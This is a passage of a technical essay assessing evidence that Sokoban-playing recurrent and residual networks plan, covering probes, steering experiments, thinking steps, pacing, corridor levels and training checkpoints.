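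A maze-solving network shows how a route can appear in the activations without anything that looks like weighing alternatives. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post on work done at the research organisation FAR AI, describes a recurrent convolutional network that marks dead ends and extends the marks back to the last junction. If every branch beyond a junction is a dead end, it marks the junction too. In a maze without loops, the unmarked squares form the path. A probe would find a perfect route to the goal, although the network never generates a route and predicts what would happen along it. The author considers the network technically a learned optimizer, but a very limited one. It is at best a borderline case of planning under the definition that Bush and colleagues use. This network is recurrent, but a feedforward one with enough layers could apply the same rule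 once per layer.

A reader raised a related doubt in a comment on *Pacing Outside the Box RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, a 2024 post that presented an early version of the work by Taufeeque and colleagues. The reader asked whether the DRC might use its extra thinking time to extract more complex features from the current position, in effect simulating a deeper feedforward network, instead of planning. But if a deep ResNet can itself plan, the DRC might be simulating a deeper network and planning at the same time.

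The evidence slightly favours the view that the 24-block ResNet plans in some sense. Its box routes take shape before its agent routes, the routes improve over many blocks, and interventions change its behaviour. Only probe results are available for the nine-block ResNet, so there is no comparable reason to favour either view.

Two experiments could separate the explanations. To test whether "never" means "wall", researchers could train a probe to detect walls after the first block and add its direction to the short route in place of the "never" direction. If that reroutes the agent just as well, the success at the first block is not evidence of a plan. They could also change a distant part of the decoded route in the middle blocks, where the probes are most accurate, and check whether the agent's next push changes. A network that uses its plan should sometimes push differently when a later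 part of its route becomes unavailable. If the next push never changed, the distant route would be a by-product.

Another useful comparison would be an untrained ResNet of the same size. A probe could be trained to predict the trained agent's moves from the untrained network's activations on the same boards. The probes for the two networks would have the same targets, so any advantage of the trained network would come from what it had learned. Neither team reports this test for its ResNet. It would show how much of the probe score comes from combining information from different parts of the board, although a trained network could still beat an untrained one without planning.

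### What a known mechanism adds

None of these tests would show how a ResNet arrives at its routes. Researchers now have a partial answer for the DRC(3,3). In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel holds one number per square of the board. They classed 59 of the channels as path channels, which store future moves. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen at the same square at different times.

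The network builds routes with plan extension kernels, which are small filters in its recurrent weights. Each time the network applies one, the filter copies activation from a square to the next one along the route. Filters that continue straight have larger weights than those that turn, so routes tend to turn only when they have to. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route, erasing it and making room for an alternative.

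The team tested this last step on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a route had faded next to a negative value. When they made the negative value positive, the route survived in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. This test is much better evidence of evaluation than a few examples of changing arrows, because it identifies the signal that removes a bad route and shows what happens without it. Nobody has run a similar test on the ResNet, where the evidence for evaluation is still a few selected levels.

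The mechanism also helps explain why probe results can be misleading. The earlier probes gave weight to both path channels and channels that only correlated with the plan. Changing the path channels directly raised the best-case causal effect from 82.5% to 86.3% for box moves, and from 20.7% to 53.2% for agent moves. A weak result from intervening with a probe may therefore be due more to the probe than to the network. If researchers steered the nine-block ResNet with its probe and saw little effect, this alone would not show that the network does not use its plan.

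The DRC's mechanism also resembles the maze network's more than one might expect. Both spread simple signals from square to square, and neither seems to calculate the length of a route. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in the DRC by starting it with two half-finished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each needed two more squares, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Competing routes suppress each other in the DRC but not in the maze network. Anyone who counts the DRC as a planner on these grounds should be willing to count a ResNet that did the same thing layer by layer.

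No one appears to have published a comparable account of a Sokoban ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic structures in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting points, but they studied no other architecture, and they warn that a ResNet may learn a different algorithm. Judging by the DRC account, a ResNet that planned the same way would need similar extension filters in each of many successive blocks, along with negative signals that start at walls and travel back through later blocks. If it had both, it would be a planner by the same standard as the DRC. If its blocks instead recognised common layouts and produced the routes that usually go with them, the ResNet could still serve as a non-planning control, and the probe scores would not be specific to planning.

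Whether or not a ResNet plans, it cannot carry routes over from earlier steps, and the DRC depends heavily on doing so. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of the DRC's path channels and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Its solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. A ResNet can therefore serve as a control in tests of whether a network keeps a plan in memory, even if it turns out to be a poor control in tests of whether a network has a plan at all.

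## Recurrent agents with fewer internal passes or no thinking steps

A ResNet differs from the DRC(3,3) in depth, parameters and memory at once. Researchers can make closer comparisons within the DRC family by changing only D, the number of recurrent layers, or N, the number of internal ticks per game step. An agent with fewer layers or ticks has less computation to plan with, so it might serve as the network presumed not to plan. Researchers can also vary how long a single trained network computes before its first move.

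### What D and N change

A DRC(D,N) runs its D layers N times at each game step, for a sequential depth of D × N layers. Raising D adds parameters, but raising N does not, because every tick reuses the same weights. Raising D also adds memory, since each layer keeps its own 32 values for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues count 987,525 parameters in their DRC(1,1) and 1,285,125 in their DRC(3,3). Each extra layer therefore adds about 149,000 parameters, so a DRC(9,1) of the same design would have an estimated 2.2 million.

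| Agent | Layers run per game step | Memory values per square | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 32 | 0.99 million |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 32 | 0.99 million |
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 96 | 1.29 million |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 288 | about 2.18 million |

The DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) differ only in how many times they repeat the same layer, so they make the cleanest comparison. The three agents that run nine layers per step have the same depth but different parameters and memory. Most published results compare the DRC(3,3) with the DRC(1,1), which differ in depth, parameters and memory.

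Guez and colleagues trained all four agents and a DRC(2,2) on unfiltered levels, and found that agents with more capacity generally did better. Among those that run nine layers per step, the DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score. The DRC(1,9) did not do as well. If repetition within a game step made a DRC plan, and planning made it succeed, one would expect the DRC(1,9) to do best and the DRC(9,1) to do worst. The DRC(1,9) may have too little memory, since it has to store everything it computes about a square in 32 values.

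The DRC(9,1) even overtook the DRC(3,3) when both were trained directly on medium levels, solving 94% of them after a billion steps compared with 91.5%. Its extra parameters and memory could easily account for the 2.5-point difference. Still, the result makes N, the number of ticks per step, a poor measure of how much an agent plans, because the DRC(9,1) has the same N as the DRC(1,1). An agent with one tick per step also repeats its computation, only more slowly. After ten game steps, the DRC(9,1) has run its whole stack ten times and kept its memory throughout.

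The team also paired the DRC(1,1) with Levin Tree Search, a search program that used the agent to suggest moves. This combination solved 94% of the hard levels but needed ten hours, while the DRC(9,1) solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. The small agent's suggestions were therefore at least compatible with a very high success rate when a program did the searching, but they may not have been essential, since an ordinary search program can solve Boxoban levels without any network.

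### Generalising from few levels

The DRC(3,3) and the DRC(1,1) differed most when Guez and colleagues trained them on fewer levels. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the share of training levels an agent solves minus the share of unseen levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels instead of 900,000, the gap was 6.5 points for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the DRC(1,1). The smaller agent also did worse when levels had extra boxes. With seven boxes, it lost 18.5 points, while the larger agent lost 3.5.

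The result fits the expectation that planners need less experience, but the smaller agent might also have learned its training levels in a worse way. This is hard to judge in reinforcement learning because an agent's own play determines what it learns from. For example, networks with only 1,000 training levels solved a smaller share even of the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection helps an agent start on easier levels and progress to harder ones.

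They therefore also trained both networks to imitate an expert's moves, which removes the need to explore. On small training sets the two networks made similar numbers of errors on the training data, yet the DRC(3,3) did better on unseen levels. This similar fit makes the comparison more useful than the one from reinforcement learning, and differences in exploration can't explain the remaining gap.

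Capacity could still explain the result. The DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters than the DRC(1,1) and, by the team's estimate, needs about three times as much computation. Extra parameters would not necessarily widen the gap by making memorising easier. Guez and colleagues cite research on learning from labelled examples in which generalisation depended on a network's architecture and the nature of its data, not simply on its capacity. The missing experiment is the same test on the DRC(1,9), which has as many parameters as the DRC(1,1). A small gap there would point to repeated computation, and a large one to parameters or memory.

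### How the thinking-step test works

Thinking steps give a DRC extra ticks before its first move. The encoded picture i stays the same while the agent cannot act, so k thinking steps run the update f another k × N times on the same input. A DRC(3,3) with five thinking steps makes its first move after 18 ticks instead of three. In effect, this raises N for the first move without retraining the network or changing the size of its memory.

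Guez and colleagues measured the gain of about 5% for DRC agents by separately training five copies of each agent and testing them on the same 5,000 medium levels. A flat LSTM with one layer and one tick gained nothing. It is a useful comparison because it has memory and could have used the extra steps, so its result shows that these don't automatically improve play. But the LSTM compresses the board into a single list of numbers, so it may be unable to improve its answer by planning or any other means.

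A ResNet cannot gain from thinking steps because it keeps no information from one step to the next. This is not evidence that it doesn't plan, since a perfect planning program that started afresh at every move and always ran to completion would also gain nothing. Giving the ResNet more computation would require adding blocks and retraining it, which would also change its parameters.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain in their DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had none. Levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions on average. Both findings suggest that the extra time helps the agent avoid early pushes that look good but spoil the level later.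 Better moves in general would not obviously produce this pattern.

### Agents that were supposed to plan less

Bush and colleagues trained two agents, DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), for 100 million game steps each, compared with 250 million for their main DRC(3,3). The DRC(9,1) has many layers but makes only one pass per game step, like an ordinary recurrent network. The DRC(1,9) has a single layer, and they describe it as low-capacity. The DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. The DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and thinking steps let it solve only another 0.8% of medium levels.

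The number of layers run during thinking can't explain the difference, because five thinking steps run 45 layers in both agents. One agent makes five passes through nine layers, and the other makes 45 passes through one layer. The 0.8% gain is also very small in absolute terms. It amounts to eight levels if the team used 1,000 medium levels, as in its main thinking-step tests.

The probes that had worked on the DRC(3,3) also found plans in the single layer of the DRC(1,9), and these plans became more accurate during the thinking steps. Steering the agent's own route with the probes worked very well. Steering a box's route worked less well, but still much better than with random directions. The internal evidence is therefore similar in kind to the evidence for the DRC(3,3), but the behavioural gain almost disappears, so a researcher who judged by behaviour alone might class the DRC(1,9) as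 a non-planner.

One possible explanation is that the DRC(1,9) forms most of its plan within the first game step, which leaves little for thinking steps to add. In the example levels that Bush and colleagues show, the DRC(9,1) took more game steps to form its plans than the other two agents, so it had more to gain from a delay. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the DRC(1,9)'s plans did improve with thinking. The improvements may have been in parts of the plan that did not determine whether it solved the level.

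In the DRC(9,1), the probes decode box routes well only at layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own route only at layers 8 and 9. Box interventions were much more successful at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network changes its box routes at layer 6 and afterwards only represents them. Intervening only at the layer where the probe was most accurate would have underestimated how much the network relies on its plan.

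Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box directions reached an F1 of 72.3% on the smallest agent, the DRC(1,1), compared with 86.4% on the DRC(3,3). (A figure caption in the paper instead gives 60% and 84%.) The probe predicted box moves in the near future well but was worse at distant ones. The DRC(1,1) also benefited from thinking steps, and its decoded plan became longer and more accurate during them. Unlike with the DRC(3,3), the levels it solved only after more thinking did not have longer solutions on average. More time seems to help this agent with short problems without enabling it to solve longer ones.

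The team concludes that the DRC(1,1) plans in a similar way to the DRC(3,3) but less far ahead. That seems likely, but they report no interventions on the DRC(1,1), so the evidence that it uses its plan is only indirect. If they are right, a comparison between the two agents is between a long-range planner and a short-range one. None of the smaller or differently shaped DRC agents is a convincing non-planner.

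### Why gains mislead across agents

It is tempting to rank agents by how much they gain from thinking steps. The gain, however, depends on how many levels an agent could already solve. Let p be the share of levels it solves without thinking, r the share of its failures that thinking rescues, and b the share of its successes that thinking spoils. Then

gain = r(1 − p) − bp

Suppose that, for two agents, thinking solves 10% of the levels they would otherwise fail (r = 0.10) and causes them to fail 1% of the levels they would otherwise solve (b = 0.01). If the first agent solves 20% of levels without thinking, its gain is 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 0.2, or 7.8 points. If the second solves 90%, its gain is 0.10 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.1 points. The first appears to benefit 78 times as much, even though r and b are the same for both. An agent that solved more than about 91% of levels without thinking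 would solve fewer with it, because it would have too few failures to correct.

Taufeeque and colleagues report enough detail about their DRC(3,3) to calculate r, the share of failures that thinking turns into successes, and b, the share of successes it turns into failures. The agent solved about 76.6% of medium levels without thinking. With six thinking steps, 6.87% of all levels changed from failures to successes and 2.23% changed from successes to failures. That makes r about 0.29 (6.87/23.4) and b about 0.03 (2.23/76.6). Thinking therefore fixed nearly three in ten failures, a much larger effect than the net gain of about five points suggests. With the same r and b, an agent that solved 20% of levels without thinking would gain 23 points, and one that solved 95% would lose slightly more than one.

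These calculations hold r and b fixed, but both will vary between real agents. The few levels that a strong agent fails are probably the hardest ones, so it may have a lower r than a weak agent even if it makes better use of time. Reporting r and b separately would show whether a small gain comes from few rescues, many spoiled levels or a lack of failures, though it would not remove this problem.

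The formula helps interpret the results for the two agents that Bush and colleagues tested. The DRC(1,9) plays worse than the DRC(9,1) on unseen levels, so it probably fails more medium levels, and a lack of failures to rescue probably doesn't explain its small gain. If the figures count only rescued levels, as the team's count for its main agent did, the DRC(1,9) must have a lower r than the DRC(9,1). If they are net gains, it might rescue many levels and spoil almost as many. The same reasoning applies to the flat LSTM, which plays poorly and should have had plenty of failed levels to rescue.

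Extra thinking steps can spoil a level that an agent would otherwise solve. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their DRC(3,3) to larger boards by replacing its final fully connected part. On one level, the adapted agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. On another it succeeded only with 32 or more, and a third level required 128. A simple search that always kept the best solution found so far would not get worse with more time. The DRC seems to follow a less orderly process that can lose a good plan after forming it.

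### Agents that make their own thinking time

The DRC(3,3) can use forced thinking steps without having been trained with them, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a likely reason. Their agent sometimes walks away from its position and comes back without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. They call this behaviour pacing and argue that it gives the agent time to develop its plan.

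There were 13,702 cycles on medium levels after overlapping ones were merged. Most started in the first five steps, when the plan is least complete and a bad push can still ruin the level. If the agent paces to gain time, forced thinking should make pacing unnecessary. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles that the DRC(3,3) otherwise made in its first five steps, and more than 60% for the DRC(1,1).

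Next, whenever the agent was about to start a cycle of n steps, the team made it take n thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels. Most of these cycles therefore seem to have had little effect beyond the time they took.

The plan also changes during cycles. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The low start supports the idea that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a plan that starts 17 points lower has more room to improve. The team matched the steps by time since the start of the level, but a stronger test would also match them by plan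 quality.

In the most direct test, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with an extra action, a no-op, that left the agent where it was. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the training run. When the no-op penalty was smaller, the agent used more no-ops, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant. The agents still solved between 60% and 70% of levels. If the cycles were accidental detours, it would be hard for the agent to replace them with no-ops, because it would have to identify a walk as useless before starting it. The team also excluded cycles that came after the agent had placed its last box, because the agent circles until time runs out once a level is lost.

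Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, explain why training might favour such pauses. They model an agent that has ordinary actions and "thought actions", which earn no reward and change only the agent's internal state. Write v(s, τ) for the reward the agent can expect from position s with internal state τ, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A thought action that changes τ to τ′ is worth γv(s, τ′). If training improves the agent's policy by selecting this action over every ordinary one, then

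v(s, τ) < γv(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′)

The new internal state must therefore improve the agent's play enough to outweigh the delay. Sokoban's step penalty increases the improvement required. With the discount of 0.97 and penalty of 0.1 that Taufeeque and colleagues report, an agent with an expected return of 9 would need one of at least 9.38 after a single pause. Real training only approximates the procedure that Hanna and Corrado analyse, so some useless pacing might remain. But pacing that persists through two billion steps of training probably improves play enough to make up for the delay and penalties.

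Under this argument, an agent can have a reason to pause even if it doesn't plan. Hanna and Corrado give an example with a row of ten positions and two internal states. In one state the agent always walks away from the goal, and in the other it always walks towards it. Early in training, the agent learns to switch states first and then walk to the goal. The pause helps by selecting a better habit, without the agent comparing possible futures. Hanna and Corrado also prove that an optimal agent never takes a thought action in their model, since it could act equally well at once. An agent that never pauses could therefore be one that uses extra time very poorly, or one that already acts well enough not to need it.

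Pacing complicates any comparison between an agent with thinking steps and the same agent "without thinking", because the second agent may already have taken several steps to think. A small gain from forced thinking could then mean that the agent had learned to pause when it needed to.

### The same network with longer corridors

Bush and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by testing one network, their DRC(3,3), on the same problem at different lengths. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance and a box and target at its far end. A second target is on the entrance square, with a box next to it and the agent next to the box. The obvious first move pushes this box onto its target, which earns a reward but blocks the corridor for good. To solve the level, the agent must push the box out of the way and enter the corridor first.

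The team counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length:

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The paper gives the second length as 6 in its description of the levels but as 4 in its results. Six is more likely because it makes the spacing even. The number of levels is also unclear, since the paper gives 80 per length but describes eight designs in eight orientations, which would make 64. Neither problem affects the order of the results.

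The agent needed one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four extra squares. That is slightly more than one square per tick, though counting in whole thinking steps makes the estimate imprecise. This rate roughly fits the mechanism that the other team later traced in its own DRC(3,3), where small filters extend a route from one square to the next. The decoded plans show the same process. In levels with 14-square corridors, the agent at first planned to push the entrance box onto the target. During the thinking steps, its planned route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the planned push changed direction once the route reached the entrance.

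Bush and colleagues steered the agent towards better play in 200 "Cutoff" levels, which follow the same idea but start the agent one square further from the entrance box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them, so p is zero and the formula for the gain reduces to r. Thinking could not turn any successes into failures, and differences in skill between agents could not confuse the result. The levels are not typical, because the researchers designed them so that a hasty push would lead to failure.

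Unlike the original agent in the other team's study, this agent had a stay-still action from the start and could have waited before pushing. It still failed every Cutoff level without forced thinking, so pacing does not reliably prevent such failures. In the other team's DRC(3,3), a probe for whether the agent was in the middle of a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network may have no general way to detect when it needs more time.

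Steering experiments on the Cutoff levels connect the extra thinking to the plan. Adding the agent's step into the corridor, the part of the route that thinking would eventually have produced, was highly successful at the second layer. Adding the correct push for the entrance box worked no better than a random direction at the second layer, but it did work at the third. The team infers that the network detects conflicts in its plan at the second layer or between the second and third, and updates the box's route at the third.

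### What a non-planning account would have to explain

The simplest alternative explanation is that the network's memory is empty when a level begins, so it may play badly until its activations resemble those it usually has later on. Any extra steps would then help, but this would not explain why a longer corridor should require more of them.

The time needed to carry information about the far box to the entrance doesn't explain the effect of corridor length. The board is eight squares wide, so a corridor of 10 or 14 squares has to bend, and its far end can be at most seven rows or columns from its entrance. The DRC(3,3) runs nine layers before its first move, and each can carry information one square in any direction, including diagonally and through walls. The information could therefore arrive without any thinking steps. The final part of the network also reads the whole board at once.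 The delay must therefore come from a process that follows the corridor itself.

The remaining non-planning account is more specific. The network might mark the far box as unfinished, spread the mark along open squares, and apply a rule against blocking any marked square. This would take longer in longer corridors, and an artificial mark at the entrance would replace the missing thinking steps. The process resembles the maze network that fills dead ends, and it need not generate alternative sequences of moves. But it would count as look-ahead, because it would use the agent's future path to change its present action. The dispute would then be only about whether the network evaluates consequences.

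Adding a second entrance to the corridor, within the agent's reach, could help settle that dispute, because the obvious first push would then do no harm. An agent that followed the rule would still avoid the push once the mark reached the first entrance, whereas one that evaluated the consequences would go ahead. The push is harmful in all the levels that Bush and colleagues describe, so those levels can't distinguish the two kinds of agent.

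The corridor test would also compare the DRC agents better than their overall gains do. The DRC(1,9), DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) run the same number of layers per thinking step but make nine, three and one passes through their stacks. If a route grows by a fixed distance per pass, the DRC(9,1) should need many more thinking steps than the DRC(1,9) for each added stretch of corridor. If it grows by a fixed distance per layer, all three should need about the same number. The test could also include ResNets. If a ResNet extends routes block by block, it should solve corridors up to some length and fail on longer ones, and a deeper ResNet should solve longer corridors.

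## Early training checkpoints as comparisons

Researchers can avoid differences in architecture by comparing a network with an earlier copy of itself. An early checkpoint of a DRC(3,3) has the same layers, internal ticks, memory and number of parameters as the finished agent, so capacity can't explain a difference between the two, as it could if the comparison were a DRC agent with fewer layers or ticks.

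However, an early checkpoint differs from the finished agent in nearly everything the network has learned. It may be worse at recognising a corner as a dead end, getting behind a box, or keeping useful information in memory from one step to the next. It also plays worse and less consistently. If only the finished agent shows a sign of planning, any of these differences could be the reason.

It is also hard to know whether an early checkpoint plans, because a network can look ahead and still choose badly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong and concludes that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead. That network was fully trained, but the same could be true of an early checkpoint.

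If a network acquires many abilities in the same short period of training, comparing checkpoints from before and after that period won't isolate any one of them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined a program that learned chess by playing against itself, probing its network at many points in training for human chess concepts, such as whether a pawn has a clear path to promotion. Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, just as the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The network's evaluations depended mainly on material at first, and king safety and mobility became important later. The team did not test for planning and warned that probes show correlation, not causation.

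*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex chess positions. Sokoban researchers could similarly pick out levels that an agent learns to solve only late in training, although it might learn them late for reasons unrelated to planning.

### Decoded plans and the benefit of thinking time

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) agent every million game steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they trained new single-square probes on games played by that checkpoint and measured how well the probes could decode the agent's future moves and box pushes. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved only when it had five thinking steps.

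Probe scores and the number of extra levels were strongly correlated at all three layers. Most of the rise in probe scores came early, although scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat below the finished agent's. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent reliably benefits from thinking only once it represents its future moves well enough. They take the fact that the two emerge together as a sign that the agent uses these representations to plan.

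They also tested whether the decoded plan became more accurate while the agent was thinking, by comparing the probe's macro F1 after the first of the 15 extra ticks with its macro F1 after the last. This improvement also appeared early in training, and checkpoints with larger improvements tended to gain more levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of thinking for much longer, through two billion training steps. They measured it as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the success rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared within 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then stayed stable on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the agent got better at judging when to think on medium levels, which would fit the pacing they observed.

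The gain from thinking steps could also have declined simply because the agent had fewer failures left to correct. Its success on medium levels without thinking steps rose from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 76.6% at the end of training. If thinking had always corrected the same share of failures and spoiled the same share of successes as it did in the finished agent, the gain would have been about 14 percentage points at 100 million steps and about five at the end. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the agent was using its extra time less well.

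The correlation that Bush and colleagues found doesn't cover this later period, because their checkpoints stop at 50 million steps. In the other team's run, the benefit on medium levels was still growing at that point and later fell, while the agent kept improving. If probe scores also keep rising slowly, as the gap between 50 million steps and the finished agent suggests, a plot of all of training would probably show a weaker correlation. The two teams used different training settings, so their step counts don't correspond exactly.

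Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar benefit over training in their DRC(1,1), but the evidence is weaker. For that agent, they compared no thinking steps with whichever number worked best. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate a benefit, and this agent's success rate was especially noisy because its training was unstable.

### Why co-emergence is weak evidence

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose that, over five checkpoints, an agent's probe score rises by 3, 1, 3 and 1 points, while the number of extra levels it solves with thinking rises by 1, 3, 1 and 3. The correlation between the two quantities is 0.94, but the correlation between their changes is −1, because each rises most when the other rises least.

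A strong correlation is therefore expected whether or not the decoded plan makes thinking useful. Having 50 checkpoints doesn't help much, because they all come from one training run and each differs only slightly from the one before. The agent's general skill is an obvious common cause. The DRC(3,3) that Guez and colleagues trained already solved most unfiltered levels after 20 million steps, so the first 50 million steps probably include most of an agent's progress from random play to competence.

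The probe scores can also rise simply because training makes the agent less erratic, since the probes' labels are the agent's own future moves. A weak agent fails many levels and wanders until time runs out, so the direction from which it next enters a given square may be close to arbitrary. Bush and colleagues were right to retrain their probes at each checkpoint, but this doesn't make the labels equally predictable across checkpoints. The chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues used avoid this problem, because a pawn's path to promotion is clear or blocked regardless of who is playing.

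Researchers could record the finished agent's games, replay them to each checkpoint, and train probes on the checkpoint's activations to predict the finished agent's next moves. The target would be the same at every stage of training, so a rising score would have to come from changes in the activations. A rising score would not show that the checkpoint itself planned those moves, since it might only have learned to represent the board in a way that makes good moves easier to predict. Researchers could also train a probe on the finished network's activations to predict an early checkpoint's moves. If this probe and one trained on the checkpoint's own activations both fail, those moves are probably too erratic to predict.

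The improvement in probe scores during thinking is a better measure, because the scores after the first and last ticks have the same target. But a higher score means only that the decoded plan agrees more closely with what the agent goes on to do. The score would still rise if the agent replaced a good plan with a bad one while thinking and then followed the bad one. Bush and colleagues also trained their probes on activations from the last tick of each game step. After a single tick from an empty memory, the activations may be unlike any the probe was trained on, so part of the improvement could come from the memory filling up.

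### Levels gained and levels lost

In their main text, Bush and colleagues refer to the additional levels that an agent can solve with thinking steps. An appendix shows that they counted levels the agent failed by default and solved with five thinking steps, without subtracting levels it solved by default and failed with thinking steps, so the count is not the net increase in levels solved.

This matters because anything that disturbs an agent will turn some failures into successes. Suppose that thinking steps did nothing useful but changed the agent's play enough to make its second attempt at a level independent of its first. If the agent solves each level with probability p, then

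share of levels gained = (1 − p) × p

share of levels lost = p × (1 − p)

The net benefit is zero, but the count of gained levels grows with the success rate until that rate reaches 50%. Out of 1,000 levels, an agent that solved 2% would appear to gain about 20, and one that solved 30% would appear to gain 210. Real agents find most levels either reliably easy or reliably hard, so disturbance would change far fewer results. Still, it could make the count rise early in training, along with the probe scores, even if thinking did not help.

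Disturbance can't explain the whole benefit of thinking steps in a fully trained agent. At the rates Taufeeque and colleagues measured in their agent, out of 1,000 medium levels, six thinking steps would let it solve about 69 that it would otherwise fail and make it fail about 22 that it would otherwise solve. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if each change were equally likely to go either way. But the net benefit would be only about 47 levels, so counting only the gains would overstate it by almost half.

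Bush and colleagues report that their finished agent's overall success also improves with more thinking steps, but they don't report this for earlier checkpoints. The other team measured net gains over training, so a real benefit does emerge early, at least in their run. The doubt mainly concerns the earliest checkpoints in the correlation, where the real benefit is presumably smallest and disturbance could account for a larger share of the levels gained.

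### One of several lines of evidence

Bush and colleagues describe three types of convergent evidence: probes can decode plans, the plans develop as the agent computes, and the plans influence what it does. They present co-emergence under the third type, together with the steering experiments, and their case does not depend on it. The steering experiments test causation directly, which makes them a good answer to the objection that correlation can't establish planning.

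Co-emergence plays only a modest role, however. The checkpoint study could have counted against the team's account. If the agent had benefited from thinking long before a probe could decode any plan, it would have been hard to argue that the benefit came from improving that plan. But lines of evidence are most convincing together when they have different weaknesses. The probe scores, the improvement during thinking and co-emergence all rely on the agent's later moves as labels, so a problem with those labels would affect all three. The steering experiments are more independent, because the team judged them by the route the agent took.

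### When the mechanism appears in the weights

In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this dependence on current behaviour by examining the weights at each checkpoint. They used the same DRC(3,3) whose thinking benefit the 2024 study had tracked. They looked for the mechanism that lets competing routes suppress each other, focusing on the channels that store box pushes planned for the near future. For these, they calculated the average weight connecting channels for the same direction (self) and the average weight connecting channels for different directions (cross). They combined the two as

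score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

A planned push to the right strengthens other planned pushes to the right when self is positive, and weakens planned pushes in other directions when cross is negative. The score is +1 when self is positive and cross is negative, and −1 when both signs are reversed.

| Training steps | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 million | both near zero | about −1 |
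| 10–19 million | self becomes positive, cross becomes negative | rises sharply |
| 19 million | both have the expected signs | +1 |
| 2 billion | self about 0.5, cross about −0.2 | +1 |

The pattern was in place by 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. It may have come before the benefit of thinking, most of which appeared within 70 million steps. This would make sense if the network first acquired a way of choosing between routes and then learned to use it better. But some of the benefit could have appeared before 19 million steps, since 70 million is only the point by which most of it was present.

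The score also doesn't measure how strong the competition is. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give a score of +1, just as 0.5 and −0.2 do, so a network could reach +1 while the competition was too weak to affect its play. The weights kept growing long after 19 million steps. The team could test the competition's strength by cutting these connections at successive checkpoints, as they did in the finished network, and finding when this starts to change the agent's choices. The channel labels come from the finished network, so the analysis would also miss any other channels that stored routes early in training.

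Checkpoints from before 10 million steps seem to lack this way of selecting between routes, so they are good candidates for a full-capacity network that does not search. They might still extend a single route, which would count as look-ahead if they used it to choose a move. They would also play much worse than the finished agent. Comparing them with a checkpoint from just after 19 million steps would reduce the difference in playing strength, but the AlphaZero results suggest that many other abilities could change over the same few million steps.

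Transformers trained on a simpler task provide a clearer example of a non-planning checkpoint. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), researchers trained them from scratch on graph problems that required planning three or four steps ahead. The models first learned which points were connected, and their accuracy on new graphs rose to about 1/k, the rate expected from guessing among k branches. The successful models then abruptly learned the full multi-step strategy. A checkpoint from before that change is a convincing non-planner on this task because guessing accounts for its score. But accuracy rises sharply when the strategy appears, so this comparison can't separate planning from performance either.

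Some models never learned the strategy and memorised their training graphs instead. Such a model could be a very useful comparison because it has had full training and fits its training graphs without a general way of planning. However, the study reports these failures in particular configurations of depth and branching. A well-matched comparison would need one model that succeeded and one that failed on the same configuration, starting from different random weights.

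### Better ways to use checkpoints
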